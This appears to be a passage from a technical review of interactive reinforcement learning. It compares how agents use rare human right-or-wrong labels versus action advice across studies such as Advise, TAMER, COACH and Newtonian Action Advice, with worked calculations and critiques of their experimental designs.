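*Effect of human guidance and state space size on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Suay and Chernova, 2011) repeated the comparison on a physical robot, a small humanoid called Nao. The robot had to look at magnetic objects, pick them up and sort them into two cups. All rewards came from the teacher, and guidance narrowed the robot's 11 actions to between two and five. The researchers ran the task with a simple description of the objects, which gave 360 states, and a detailed one, which gave 6,480.

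| Average per training run | 360 states, feedback only | 360 states, feedback and guidance | 6,480 states, feedback only | 6,480 states, feedback and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States visited | 22 | 11 | 69 | 43 |
| Actions taken | 135 | 82 | 367 | 201 |
| Training time in minutes | 18 | 14 | 55 | 31 |

The drop in states visited fits the idea that guidance works by keeping the robot away from irrelevant situations. Guidance also saved a larger share of the training time in the larger version (44%) than in the smaller one (22%). But each figure is an average of only three runs, all taught by a roboticist who had practised many times.

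Both studies compare feedback plus guidance with feedback alone. They show that adding guidance about the next action to judgements of past ones helps, but not how well guidance would work alone. The guided robots could also receive two messages per action, while the others received one. In Suay and Chernova's experiment, the teacher's time was not scarce either. The teacher responded to each of the first 20 actions, and then to the five actions following every mistake. Guidance did let the teacher become less involved sooner, because the robot made fewer mistakes.

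In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Senft, Baxter and colleagues (2017) came closer to testing advice without explicit feedback. They rebuilt Sophie's kitchen and had 40 people use two systems with the same learning algorithm. In one, the teacher could give feedback and guidance, as in the original. In the other, the robot looked at the object or place it planned to use next, and the teacher had two seconds to choose a different action. The second system learned faster and more safely. But the teacher could command any action in the second system, while guidance in the first could not send the robot to another part of the kitchen, so the systems differed in both what the teacher could tell the robot and when.

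The second system also depends on an attentive teacher. If the teacher does not intervene, the robot treats silence as approval and gives its planned action a reward of 0.25, half of what a corrected action earns. If the teacher responds on only a fifth of the steps, an untrained robot would mostly be rewarding its own guesses.

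## How a learner can use rare right-or-wrong labels

A person's "wrong" label can change an agent's behaviour a lot or hardly at all, depending on how the learning algorithm uses it. Griffith and colleagues compared four algorithms that received the same kind of labels from the same simulated teacher. Their results help distinguish the limits of the feedback from the limits of the algorithm using it.

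### Four ways to use the same labels

Suppose the best move in one cell of the grid world is to go right. The agent has tried going up, down and right there, and the person labeled the first two moves "wrong" and the third "right". The agent has never tried going left.

Reward shaping, action biasing and control sharing all first turn the labels into numbers. A table H holds +100 for "right", −100 for "wrong" and 0 for an action without a label. A weight B sets how much the number counts. In the 2013 experiment, B rose by 1 with each label and fell by 0.001 at every other step, so a single label had no influence after about 1,000 steps.

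In reward shaping, the agent adds B × H to the reward for the move and then updates its Q-value as usual. The label's effect spreads to neighbouring cells like that of any other reward. Griffith and colleagues found that agents could get stuck in endless loops when labels were rare or mistaken. In one of their games, they had to reduce the reward for a "right" from 100 to 1 to prevent this.

Action biasing applies the label only when the agent chooses an action, and doesn't change the Q-values. The agent takes the action with the highest Q + B × H. In the example, right gets a bonus of 100, so the agent chooses it unless the Q-value of left is more than 100 points higher.

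In control sharing, the agent takes the action with the highest H with probability B (capped at 1), and otherwise follows its own policy. Just after a label, it therefore does what the labels favour, however strong its own evidence against that action. Both action biasing and control sharing come from work that Knox and Stone began in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010). They tested eight ways of combining feedback with the task's reward, and these two did best.

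The fourth algorithm, Advise, treats labels as evidence about which action is best. For each action it keeps Δ, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. If labels have accuracy C, the probability that an action is optimal, judged by its own labels alone, is

C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

This formula allows for several optimal actions in a state. Griffith and colleagues go on to assume that there is only one, which makes a label on one action evidence about the others too. The probability of choosing action a is then proportional to

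C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Finally, the agent multiplies these probabilities by those of its own policy and rescales the products to add up to 1. It gets its own probabilities by keeping a range of plausible values for each Q-value, drawing from those ranges many times and counting how often each action has the highest value. The table shows the calculation for the example, with C = 0.8 and an agent whose own experience wrongly favours up.

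| | Left | Up | Down | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Probability of being optimal, from its own labels | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Probability if only one action is optimal | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Agent's own policy | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Combined policy | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

Three labels are enough to reverse the agent's preference for up. Each extra "right" multiplies an action's weight by C/(1 − C), which is 4 at 80% accuracy but only 1.2 at 55%, so an unreliable label has little influence. Labels don't lose influence over time. In a state without labels, all actions get the same weight and the agent follows its own policy.

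### What happened when labels became rare

Griffith and colleagues tested the four algorithms on two small games. Pac-Man used a 5×5 grid with two food pellets and one ghost, and Frogger used a 4×4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. Winning added 500 points and losing subtracted 500. One of the researchers marked the best action in every state by hand, and the simulated teacher used these marks to label the agent's moves. Each result is an average over 500 runs of 300 episodes.

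The paper's results table contains an error. The heading "Reduced Consistency" is above the values L = 0.1 and C = 1.0, which describe rare but perfect labels, and "Reduced Frequency" is above L = 1.0 and C = 0.55. Griffith and colleagues' shorter version of the paper has the same mismatch. The headings agree with the text of both versions, where column 3, which contains control sharing's score of −2.87, is described as the most extreme case of harm from reduced consistency.

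The amount of information in the labels also indicates that the headings are correct. When an agent picks at random among four actions, perfect labels on a tenth of its steps carry about 0.08 bits per step, while labels with 55% accuracy on every step carry about 0.005. The rare, perfect labels should therefore help more, and Advise gained 0.21 in Pac-Man under the heading for reduced frequency and nothing under the heading for reduced consistency.

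The next table follows the headings. Scores are total reward as a share of the maximum possible, measured from the level of an unaided agent, so a negative score means the agent did worse with the labels than without them. Each cell gives the Pac-Man score, then the Frogger score.

| Algorithm | Every step labelled, no errors | A tenth of steps labelled, no errors | Every step labelled, 55% accuracy | Half of steps labelled, 80% accuracy |
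|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | 0.14 / 0.03 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | 0.16 / 0.04 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −2.87 / −0.32 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | 0.21 / 0.16 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

When feedback availability fell from 1.0 to 0.1, Advise's gain in Pac-Man fell from 0.77 to 0.21, so it kept 27% of its gain. Action biasing kept 28%, reward shaping 26% and control sharing only 3%. Advise had the highest score at both levels, but it lost about as large a share of its gain as action biasing and reward shaping did. In Frogger, Advise kept 36%, against 25% to 29% for the others, but their gains at 0.1 availability are so small that rounding could shift those percentages considerably.

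A bad way of using labels can waste nearly all the value of rare feedback. In Pac-Man, however, three quite different algorithms lost about the same share of that value, so the loss there may come largely from the scarcity of labels. The choice of algorithm mattered far more when labels were inaccurate. Action biasing gives a label the same weight whether the teacher is right 55% or 100% of the time, so it followed many wrong labels.

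The comparison also favours Advise. The researchers gave it the labels' true accuracy. They tuned the other algorithms for perfect, constant labels and kept those settings when the labels got worse, though they acknowledge that different settings might have helped. Even so, action biasing beat Advise in Pac-Man at L = 0.5 and C = 0.8.

However, retuning for every task is itself a burden. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 labelled states, Advise still improved learning, while the other three algorithms had almost no effect. Griffith and colleagues explain that in those three, the influence of labels decayed too quickly for a task that takes much longer to learn.

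Advise needs an estimate of the person's accuracy. When the agent assumed 55% but the true accuracy was 80%, the labels hardly helped. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) let the agent estimate accuracy as it learned, by comparing the labels with its own experience. At L = 0.2 in the small Pac-Man game, a simulated teacher with 20% accuracy became about as useful as one with 80%, because the agent learned to reverse the less accurate teacher's labels. When the assumed accuracy was instead fixed at 80%, unreliable teachers severely reduced performance.

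Every algorithm in these experiments received right-or-wrong labels, so none of the experiments compares evaluative feedback with action advice. Bignold and colleagues mistake Advise for a system that takes recommendations. They also write that the 2013 experiment tested it against TAMER, an algorithm for evaluative feedback, but TAMER was not in the experiment. These experiments show how much an algorithm's use of labels matters, but not whether advice would have kept more than 27% of its benefit.

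### Predicting what the person would say

Advise keeps a separate count for every action in every state. Even rare labels can cover much of a task with a few hundred states if the agent trains for many episodes, but in a task with millions of states, the agent may never see a labelled state again.

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) learns a model that predicts how the person would rate an action in a given state. The agent then chooses the action with the highest predicted rating, including in states where the person has never rated an action. In its basic form, TAMER ignores the task's own reward.

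*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network as the model so that an agent could learn from images of a bowling video game. The person gave feedback on about 4% of steps. To get more from this feedback, Deep TAMER stored all of it and trained on it again every ten steps, while the original TAMER learned from each piece once. It also applied each piece to everything the agent had done between 4 and 0.2 seconds earlier, because people need time to respond. At 20 steps per second, that is about 76 steps. An availability of 4% in this game therefore covers nearly every step, so it is not comparable with L = 0.1 in the experiment by Griffith and colleagues, where each label applied to a single move.

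Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, giving around 1,000 answers. Six of the nine agents ended up playing better than their trainers. The original TAMER failed in the same time, but Warnell and colleagues attribute this to its simpler model, which could not handle images. The experiment does not show how much reusing stored answers contributed, and the researchers did not vary how often people answered.

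The same idea can extend Advise. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz trained a neural network to predict whether an action is optimal and multiplied its output by the agent's own policy. They tested the method on a simulated robot arm with a simulated teacher that stopped giving labels after 10,000 steps. Averaged over 100 random settings of the algorithm, perfect labels raised total performance by 16% over an unaided agent, compared with 5% for a version of TAMER that also used the task's reward. The new method's gain fell to 4% when the labels were 75% accurate and disappeared at 60%, even though the researchers gave the algorithm the true accuracy each time.

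A model can also generalise wrongly. TAMER treats each rating as the correct value for that action, so mild praise can lower an estimate that strong praise has raised. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. They rewarded it many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer rewarded it once. That single reward was less than the model had predicted, so the estimate for staying fell below the estimate for driving, and the robot drove forward.

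### What silence can mean

When a person labels only a tenth of the agent's steps, the unlabelled steps may also contain information. For example, if a teacher praises good moves and ignores bad ones, silence indicates that a move was bad. The Advise algorithm does not use this information.

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked people to train a virtual dog to chase away rats that approached from different sides. In 125 of 227 training sessions, people usually responded to correct moves but not to incorrect ones. They usually responded to both in 93 sessions, and mainly to mistakes in only six.

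Their algorithm calculates how likely silence is after a correct move and after a wrong one. Suppose a trainer stays silent after 10% of the moves they consider correct and 90% of those they consider wrong, and misjudges 5% of moves. Silence then follows a correct move with probability

0.95 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.14

and a wrong move with probability 0.86. Silence is about six times as likely after a wrong move, so it is strong evidence of a mistake. With a trainer who responds equally often to both, silence carries no information.

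The algorithm can also infer the trainer's habits during training by checking how the person responds when the correct move is already clear. In the study with the virtual dog, agents that did this learned the whole task correctly in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for agents that ignored silence. In a simulated grid world with a trainer who mainly punished mistakes, agents that inferred the trainer's habits needed 14.8 explicit labels on average instead of 37.4. This was the largest reduction in the simulations, but that kind of trainer was the rarest among real people. Agents that assumed the opposite habit failed to learn the task in most runs.

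In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people label Pac-Man's moves in recorded games, then gave the labels to agents using Advise. People were silent after about 30% of moves. Agents learned faster when they treated silence as "right", even when the researchers had told people that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it could have done better. But the recorded moves were much better than random ones, and agents also did better when every move was labeled "right" than when every move was labeled "wrong". Treating silence as approval may have worked because the moves were good, regardless of what people meant by their silence.

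The human labels were more useful than those of a simulated teacher. On one of the two boards, agents scored an average of 413 points with human labels, 372 with simulated ones and 354 with none. The simulated teacher was limited to one way to win and marked other good moves as wrong, while people accepted several ways. Simulations with a single correct action per state may therefore underestimate how much human feedback can help.

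Silence is much less useful when it may mean the person is busy. In the example with probabilities of 0.14 and 0.86, suppose the trainer watches only a random tenth of the steps. The agent then gets no response after 91.4% of correct moves and 98.6% of wrong ones, so silence is only 8% more likely after a mistake. An agent that still treated it as six times as likely would soon reject good moves because nobody had seen them. Learning from silence can reduce how often an attentive person has to respond, but it cannot make up for inattention unless the agent knows when the person is watching.

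### Why stored feedback can go out of date

Reusing old labels makes sense only if the person would still give the same answers. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by having people train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without walking over certain cells. The dog followed a script. In the final round it always took a safe but slow detour, and people rated its first step from −50 to 50. The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden cells, but −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route. People judged the same step by whether it improved on what the dog had been doing.

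A quantity called the advantage captures this pattern:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the average Q-value of the actions in state s, weighted by how often the agent currently chooses each one. Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. While the agent nearly always chooses the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of +5 and deserves praise. Its advantage falls to −5 once the agent nearly always chooses the best action, so it then deserves criticism. The best action's advantage shrinks from +10 to 0, so a person who gives feedback this way will gradually stop praising it. A drop in availability can therefore mean that the agent has learned, rather than that the person has run out of time.

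MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) around this idea. It treats each piece of feedback as an estimate of the advantage and immediately makes the agent's recent actions more or less likely. If the person gives no feedback, COACH changes nothing. The original version does not store feedback, so it never applies an outdated judgement, but it also cannot learn from the same feedback twice.

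Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, added such a store to make better use of rare feedback. Their method, Deep COACH, multiplies each stored answer by the action's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the person answered. If the probability of the middle action has fallen from 0.50 when the person praised it to 0.25 now, the stored praise counts half as much, but it still counts as praise even if the person would now call the action wrong.

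Deep COACH learned two simple tasks in Minecraft from fewer than 100 answers, in 10 to 15 minutes. The trainers were two of the researchers. Late in one task, the agent sometimes lapsed into earlier mistakes, though it usually recovered. Arumugam and colleagues attribute the lapses to updates from stored experience, but they did not test whether outdated judgements caused them.

Advise can have the same problem because it assumes that a label's meaning never changes. If a person praises a detour three times while the agent is still learning, three later "wrong" labels only bring the detour's count back to zero. At an availability of 0.1, the agent would have to take the detour about 30 more times to receive those three labels. The decaying weights in action biasing and reward shaping limit this problem, but they also discard labels that are still valid.

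Action advice is less likely to go out of date. If a person names the best move in a state, it remains the best move however much the agent improves, so the agent can safely store the advice and reuse it. This holds only if people name the best move, rather than a better one they think the agent can manage.

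## Making one piece of advice last, and the direct comparison with feedback

An agent that stores advice needs to be told the best move in a state only once. It can also reuse that advice over the next few steps, where it may still hold. Newtonian Action Advice, which Krening introduced in 2018, does both. The finding that advice on 20% of steps beat critique on 98% comes from this algorithm.

The name refers to Newton's first law, under which a moving object keeps moving until a force acts on it. Advice gives the agent a push, and "friction" ends the push after S steps. Suppose the person says "go right":

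1. The agent goes right at once, whatever its own Q-values favour. It also stores "right" in a table under its current state, replacing any earlier advice there.
2. It keeps going right until it has done so for S steps in all, unless the person gives new advice. Each state it passes through also gets the entry "right", if it has no entry yet.
3. After that, the agent obeys the table wherever it finds an entry for its current state.
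4. Where it finds none, it chooses for itself, using an ordinary learning algorithm.

The agent continues to learn from the task's reward throughout, but this learning affects its behaviour only in states without an entry.

The designer sets S by multiplying the number of seconds wanted between instructions by the number of steps per second. Krening suggests starting with 2 to 8 seconds. In a game that runs at two steps per second, a person who wants to speak every four seconds needs S = 8. With S = 1, a piece of advice applies only to the state where the person gave it, though the agent still remembers it for that state.

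### Two instructions for a ten-step task

Krening tested the algorithm in Radiation World, a grid in which the agent must find an injured person and bring them to the exit while avoiding radiation. With S = 5, a simulated teacher gave two instructions, "down" and then "right". The agent finished in 10 steps with a reward of 102 in every episode, including the first. A route further from the radiation needed four instructions, took 12 steps and earned 100. Because the agent always followed its table, it would never have switched from this route to the slightly better one. Krening sees an advantage in this because people get the behaviour they asked for.

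Most of the saving in the two-instruction example comes from the agent following each instruction for several steps. An agent could do the same with feedback by moving in the same direction for five steps after hearing "correct". The table compares the number of answers needed for the ten-step route, based on the earlier average of 2.25 labels to find the best of four actions. The counts are for an agent that can return to a state after a wrong move and remembers what the person said there.

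| How far one answer reaches | Pieces of advice | Right-or-wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| One state | 10 | 22.5 |
| Five steps in the same direction | 2 | 4.5 |

Continuation divides both numbers by five, while switching from labels to advice divides them by 2.25. An experiment that compared continued advice with single-state labels would find a more than elevenfold difference, most of which would come from the continuation algorithm.

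The example also suits S = 5 unusually well, because the route is five steps down and five steps right, and the teacher gave advice at the two places where it was needed. With S = 3, the agent would have started choosing its own actions two steps before the corner.

### Advice on 20% of steps against critique on 98%

To compare advice with feedback, Krening used a teacher that had a recommended move for every square and answered at random moments. The critique agent used the form of policy shaping that Griffith and colleagues introduced. Both agents were built on Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a range of plausible values for each Q-value. Krening presents the result as learning curves and does not calculate how much of their benefit advice and feedback each kept as answers became rarer.

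The 2018 paper describes the teacher's random draw with the inequality reversed. As written, the rule would have the teacher give critique on 2% of steps and advice on 80%. This must be a mistake, because the advice agents did better as the stated percentage rose from 20 to 90.

Neither the text nor the captions give the value of S for this comparison. Krening used the same teacher in tests with S = 1 and S = 5, so either is possible. With either value, the content and timing of the messages alone cannot explain the result.

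Suppose first that S was 1. An agent that gets advice on 20% of its visits to a state waits five visits on average to learn the best move there. An agent that gets labels on 98% of visits, remembers them and never repeats a rejected move needs 2.25/0.98, or about 2.3 visits. It also makes about 1.5 mistakes per state before finding the best move, compared with 3 for the advised agent. The critique agent should therefore have won if its algorithm had used labels as decisively as Newtonian Action Advice uses advice, so it must have lost because of how it used them.

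If S was 5, so that each instruction lasted five steps, continuation could explain the result. Advice given on 20% of steps would then direct the agent on 67% of steps (1 − 0.8⁵). Some of the continued advice would be wrong, but most states would have an entry in the table after one or two visits. The critique agent had no equivalent way to extend an answer to the next few states.

Policy shaping is designed to respond cautiously to feedback. Under its formula, an agent with no experience of its own that assumes feedback is 80% accurate raises the probability of an action from 25% to 57% after one "correct" and to 96% after three. If it assumes 55% accuracy, the first "correct" raises the probability only to 29%, and the agent needs 17 to pass 90%. Newtonian Action Advice raises the probability to 100% after one instruction. Krening does not report what accuracy the critique agent assumed.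 Caution protects an agent from mistaken labels, but Krening's teacher never deviated from its table, so the test favoured an agent that obeys without question over a cautious one.

The critique teacher accepted only the move in the table, which may also have put feedback at a disadvantage. On an open grid with the goal below and to the right, moving down and moving right are often equally good, but this teacher would call one of them wrong. An advice teacher can name either move without discouraging the other.

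Other experiments show how much it matters whether an agent reliably follows advice. *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) describes a study in which 24 people gave spoken advice to four versions of a Q-learning agent. One version followed each instruction for five steps. Another followed it only with a certain probability over five steps, which the paper describes as similar to policy shaping. The first version earned more reward in less time and with less advice. Both versions received advice, so the type of input cannot explain the difference between them.

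In *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction*, Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues had people guide an agent through a Minecraft maze. An agent that followed advice 60% of the time took more steps per episode than agents that always followed it.

To separate the effect of the channel from that of the algorithm, Krening's experiment would need at least one more condition, in which an agent receives labels but acts on them as decisively as the advice agent acts on instructions. The experiments by Koert and colleagues and by Kircher came closer to this because the agent stored both kinds of answer in the same way. They found little difference between the channels.

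### When continued advice leads into a wall

Continuing an instruction can also hurt performance. When Krening's teacher gave advice on a random 20% of steps, the agent with S = 5 did better at first than the agent with S = 1. In later episodes, the S = 5 agent earned less reward and took more steps because it kept walking into walls.

Suppose the correct route turns right at a corner, and the teacher says "down" one cell above it. With S = 5, the agent moves into the corner and then pushes against the wall for four more steps, unless the teacher speaks again. At 20% availability, the agent has a 41% chance of wasting all four. If the table had no entry for the corner, it now has "down", so the agent keeps pushing until the teacher corrects it.

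Krening blames the simulated teacher for this. A person who saw the agent stuck at a wall would quickly correct it, and people who give little advice tend to choose the most important moments. Krening warns that researchers who relied on the simulation alone might have wrongly rejected the larger value of S.

The algorithm itself may be part of the cause. In Krening's 2019 version, a recent instruction takes priority over the table. Even if the table already has the correct entry for the corner, "right", the agent still follows the instruction "down" from the cell above and hits the wall. A teacher that speaks at random moments would keep causing this, however long training lasts. The agent could avoid the problem by checking the table at every step after the first.

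Having an agent keep following a piece of advice does not always save human effort, either. In a study by Srivastava and colleagues, people guiding agents through a maze without hazards gave slightly less advice to an agent that followed each instruction for one step than to one that followed it for five. The researchers suggest that people may have interrupted the five steps to change the agent's direction. In a maze with water that ended the task, the five-step agent needed the least advice. The one-step agent earned the highest reward in both mazes, which people could see only in part.

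### Advice on 1% of steps

In *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*, Frazier and Riedl (2019) tested much rarer advice. Their agent had to cross a 20×20 map to reach a character on the far side, using only images of its surroundings. Much of the map looked alike, including a corridor between hedges, so the agent could need to act differently in places that looked similar.

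Newtonian Action Advice normally needs a list of distinct states for its table, and this task does not provide one. Frazier and Riedl therefore combined continuation with a neural network that estimated Q-values from the images, and set S to 2. Their agent followed advice only when it had low confidence in its own estimates, whereas Krening's always followed it. They compared their agent with Feedback Arbitration, which uses the same confidence check but does not continue the advice. Despite its name, Feedback Arbitration takes action advice in this experiment, not evaluative feedback. A third agent learned without help.

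The simulated teacher advised on 5% or 1% of steps, with an accuracy of 100% or 50%. When it was meant to be wrong, it gave random advice, which can be correct by chance. If half of its advice was random and spread evenly over four directions, about 62% of all its advice would have been correct.

Both advised agents learned much faster than the unaided one, even though the unaided agent could take up to 1,500 actions per episode, compared with 1,000 for the advised agents. The agent that continued its advice learned fastest. Advice helped more when it was given on 5% of steps rather than 1%, and when it was accurate, but even inaccurate advice was better than none.

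The agent that kept following each piece of advice also spent less time along the walls and moved more evenly through the hedge corridor. Frazier and Riedl argue that continuing to follow an instruction helps where the images give the agent too little information to choose a move. This benefit is specific to tasks where many places look alike, and it would not arise in Krening's fully visible grid.

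The nominal percentages may understate how often advice influenced the agents. At 5% availability, a teacher gives about 50 pieces of advice in 1,000 steps, but the two advised agents used advice an average of 73 and 76 times per episode. These counts probably include repeated use of the same advice, since the agents keep advice in a queue for some time.

Frazier and Riedl compared two levels of advice availability with an unaided agent, which is the right design for measuring what share of its benefit advice keeps when it is rarer. But they show the effect of rarer advice only as curves, and none of their agents received evaluative feedback. The results show that very rare advice can still help, but not that it keeps more of its benefit than equally rare feedback does.

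### Giving feedback the same memory

In a 2021 study, Bignold and colleagues let agents reuse old advice or feedback. The agents learned to drive the underpowered car up a hill, a task the researchers divided into 400 states with three actions each. The advice agent stored one recommended action per state. The feedback agent stored one judgement for each action it had tried in a state, and could add the same bonus or penalty to its reward whenever it repeated that action there.

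Both agents reused a stored answer with a probability that started at 80% and fell by 5% each episode, so that old mistakes would gradually lose their influence. The simulated teacher never answered the same question twice. The researchers compared these agents with others that used each answer only once. The table shows the average number of answers per experiment.

| Simulated teacher | Labels used once | Labels stored | Advice used once | Advice stored |
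|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 58,355 | 668 | 54,083 | 253 |
| Realistic | 486,503 | 117 | 134,590 | 255 |
| Pessimistic | 500,499 | 47 | 193,170 | 63 |

The optimistic teachers were always available and always correct. The realistic teachers had the rates measured in a trial with people, which were 27% availability and 48% accuracy for feedback, and 47% availability and 95% accuracy for advice. The pessimistic teachers had half those rates. Only the optimistic teachers, whose time was not scarce, allow an equal comparison of the two channels.

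With these teachers, storing answers saved far more effort than switching between feedback and advice. It cut feedback labels by a factor of 87 and pieces of advice by a factor of 214. The advice agent learned as fast as before, and the feedback agent only slightly more slowly. Feedback required only 8% more answers than advice when the agents discarded every answer, because the teacher had to respond at each step, but 2.6 times as many when both agents stored them.

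Some of that remaining difference also comes from the algorithm. With three actions, finding the best one by elimination takes 1.67 labels on average. If both agents visited about the same number of states, the feedback agent received 2.6 labels per state, close to the maximum of three. Because it treated labels as reward, it could keep trying other actions and receiving labels for them after earlier labels had already identified the best one.

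With the realistic feedback teacher, an agent that used each label once never found the best solution, while one that stored its labels learned faster than an unaided agent. Advice helped even when the agent used each piece only once, but an agent that stored its advice learned the task almost immediately. An experiment without storage would therefore have suggested that this teacher's feedback was of little use, even though an algorithm that stored the labels could benefit from it.

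The success of the stored labels is surprising because a right-or-wrong label with 48% accuracy should be no better than a coin toss. The way the researchers simulated mistakes may explain it. They describe replacing the recommended action with a suboptimal one. If the feedback teacher judged the agent's move against this replacement, the teacher would still correctly reject some bad moves, and about 66% of its labels on random moves would be right.

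The low number of stored labels is also hard to explain. At 27% availability, an action the agent tries ten times in the same state has a 96% chance of receiving a label, so the total should not fall from 668 to 117 over a long run. Bignold and colleagues think the counts are low because their method of reusing answers limits the opportunities for new ones. But the advice agent used the same method and still received 255 pieces of advice from its realistic teacher. The counts for the optimistic teachers are easier to interpret.

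Because the rates for the two channels differ so much, the study cannot show whether advice or feedback loses less of its benefit as availability falls. But it shows that the comparison can change greatly if the agent remembers only one of them.

### The cost of remembering mistakes

An agent that stores advice also stores any mistakes in it. Bignold and colleagues tested an agent that always obeyed stored advice from the realistic teacher, much as Newtonian Action Advice does. It did better than an unaided agent at first, but as it collected more wrong entries, it could no longer build enough momentum to climb the hill. At 95% accuracy, about 13 of 255 stored actions would be wrong. Another agent had the same teacher but gradually relied less on its stored advice, and it did not have this problem.

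Newtonian Action Advice lets the person overwrite a wrong entry, whereas the teacher in this experiment had only one chance per state. But the person must notice the mistake and answer again. If they are rarely available, a wrong entry can stay in use for a long time. Krening's simulated comparison did not test this, because its teacher always followed the same table.

With the pessimistic teacher, whose advice was correct less than half the time, the agent that stored advice performed worse than the one that used it once, because it repeated the teacher's mistakes. Neither feedback agent solved the task with this teacher. Storing advice makes good advice last longer when answers are rare, but the advice must be more accurate to be useful.

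### Advice that covers many states

A person can save even more effort by stating a rule. For the underpowered car, two rules are enough: if the car is moving right, accelerate right, and otherwise accelerate left. In Bignold and colleagues' study, an agent that received these two rules learned about as well as one that stored 254 separate pieces of advice. In a driving simulation with 11,520 combinations of state and action, two rules about turning away from obstacles replaced 232 pieces of advice.

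The researchers organised the rules as a decision tree. When the person disagrees with an action based on an earlier rule, the system shows them the current state and the state for which they made that rule. The person then names a difference between the two states that justifies a different action, so they can correct a rule without knowing the whole tree.

Two rules may not take less time to give than 254 pieces of advice, because the person has to work out a condition as well as an action for each rule. Bignold and colleagues did not measure this time, but they expect rules to take more thought. Their simulated teacher also started with a complete set of correct rules, while a person would have to devise them.

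Rules and stored advice can also mislead an agent if they cover too little of the task. One simulated teacher knew what to do only near the bottom of the valley. Agents that received its advice, whether as 45 separate answers or as three rules, ended up performing worse than an unaided agent. Bignold and colleagues suspect these agents relied on the advice for too long.

They tested rules only for advice, arguing that feedback would not allow a suitable comparison. But a person could also give feedback as a rule, such as "accelerating in the direction of motion is correct". Such a rule identifies the best action before the agent reaches the state, so it has the same content and timing as advice. The distinction between advice and feedback therefore matters less when a judgement covers future actions.

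If the person cannot state a rule, the agent can try to infer where else the advice applies. *A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) describes an agent that reuses advice in states similar to the one where the person gave it, with a probability that starts at 80% and declines over time. Reusing advice in similar states is useful for robots because their sensors may never record exactly the same state twice.

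Advice imitation goes further by training a model to predict what the person would advise. The agent can then follow its predictions in states where the person has given no advice. TAMER extends feedback in the same way, by predicting the person's ratings. In both cases the agent needs a way to recognise unfamiliar states, because a model trained on a few examples may make confident predictions where none of those examples apply.

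## How often people answer, and how often they are right

In most simulations so far, researchers chose how often the simulated teacher answered and how accurately. Real people may answer more often, or make fewer mistakes, when they recommend an action than when they evaluate one. If so, an experiment that sets availability and accuracy equal for advice and feedback leaves out part of the difference between them.

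### Half a second to answer

Bignold and colleagues measured how often people answered and how often they were right in a trial with twenty university students who had no experience of machine learning. Each student taught a Q-learning agent to drive the underpowered car, ten by giving action advice and ten by giving evaluative feedback. In a five-minute introduction, the researchers explained the best strategy, which is to drive as high as possible up one side of the valley and then accelerate the other way. Each student taught for one episode and stopped when they thought the agent had learned the task or when they were tired of helping.

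At every step, the student had 500 milliseconds to press one of two keys. The keys meant "left" and "right" for students giving advice, and approval or disapproval of the agent's last move for students giving feedback. Students in either group could also do nothing or change the length of the window by 25%.

Bignold and colleagues later used these results to set the rates for their realistic simulated teachers. The rates were 47.3% availability and 94.9% accuracy for advice, and 26.9% availability and 48.5% accuracy for feedback.

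The students who gave advice chose between two actions, so perfect advice would have carried one bit per answer. If errors were equally likely in both directions, advice with 94.9% accuracy carried 0.71 bits per answer, or about a third of a bit per step at that availability. On the same assumption, feedback with 48.5% accuracy carried less than a thousandth of a bit per answer, so it was about as informative as random feedback.

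The difference in accuracy is far too large to be due to chance (t = 14.6), but the difference in availability is much less certain (p = 0.11). If people answered equally often through both channels, a gap at least this large would still appear in about one trial in nine. Researchers normally require a p-value below 0.05. Bignold and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1146 because they had few participants, and so called the difference significant. That threshold is exactly the p-value of another of their results, on how well students thought the agent followed their advice. Repeating the trial with more people would be a better response to a small sample than accepting weaker evidence. The students who advised also answered on more than twice as many steps in total (p = 0.037), but that count depends on how long each student kept going.

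Some of the gap in availability may result from the agent's success. Agents that received advice reached higher speeds and visited more states. Students answered most often in the states at the edges, which the car reaches only once it has learned to drive well.

The trial also provides little evidence about people who are short of time, because every student watched every step. Suppose a person watches only a random tenth of the steps and answers at the same rates while watching. If the agent visits a state ten times, the chance of at least one answer there falls from almost 100% to 38% at the advice rate, and from 96% to 24% at the feedback rate. If people really do answer more often when they advise, this gives advice some protection when time is scarce, because it keeps 38% of its original coverage while feedback keeps 25%.

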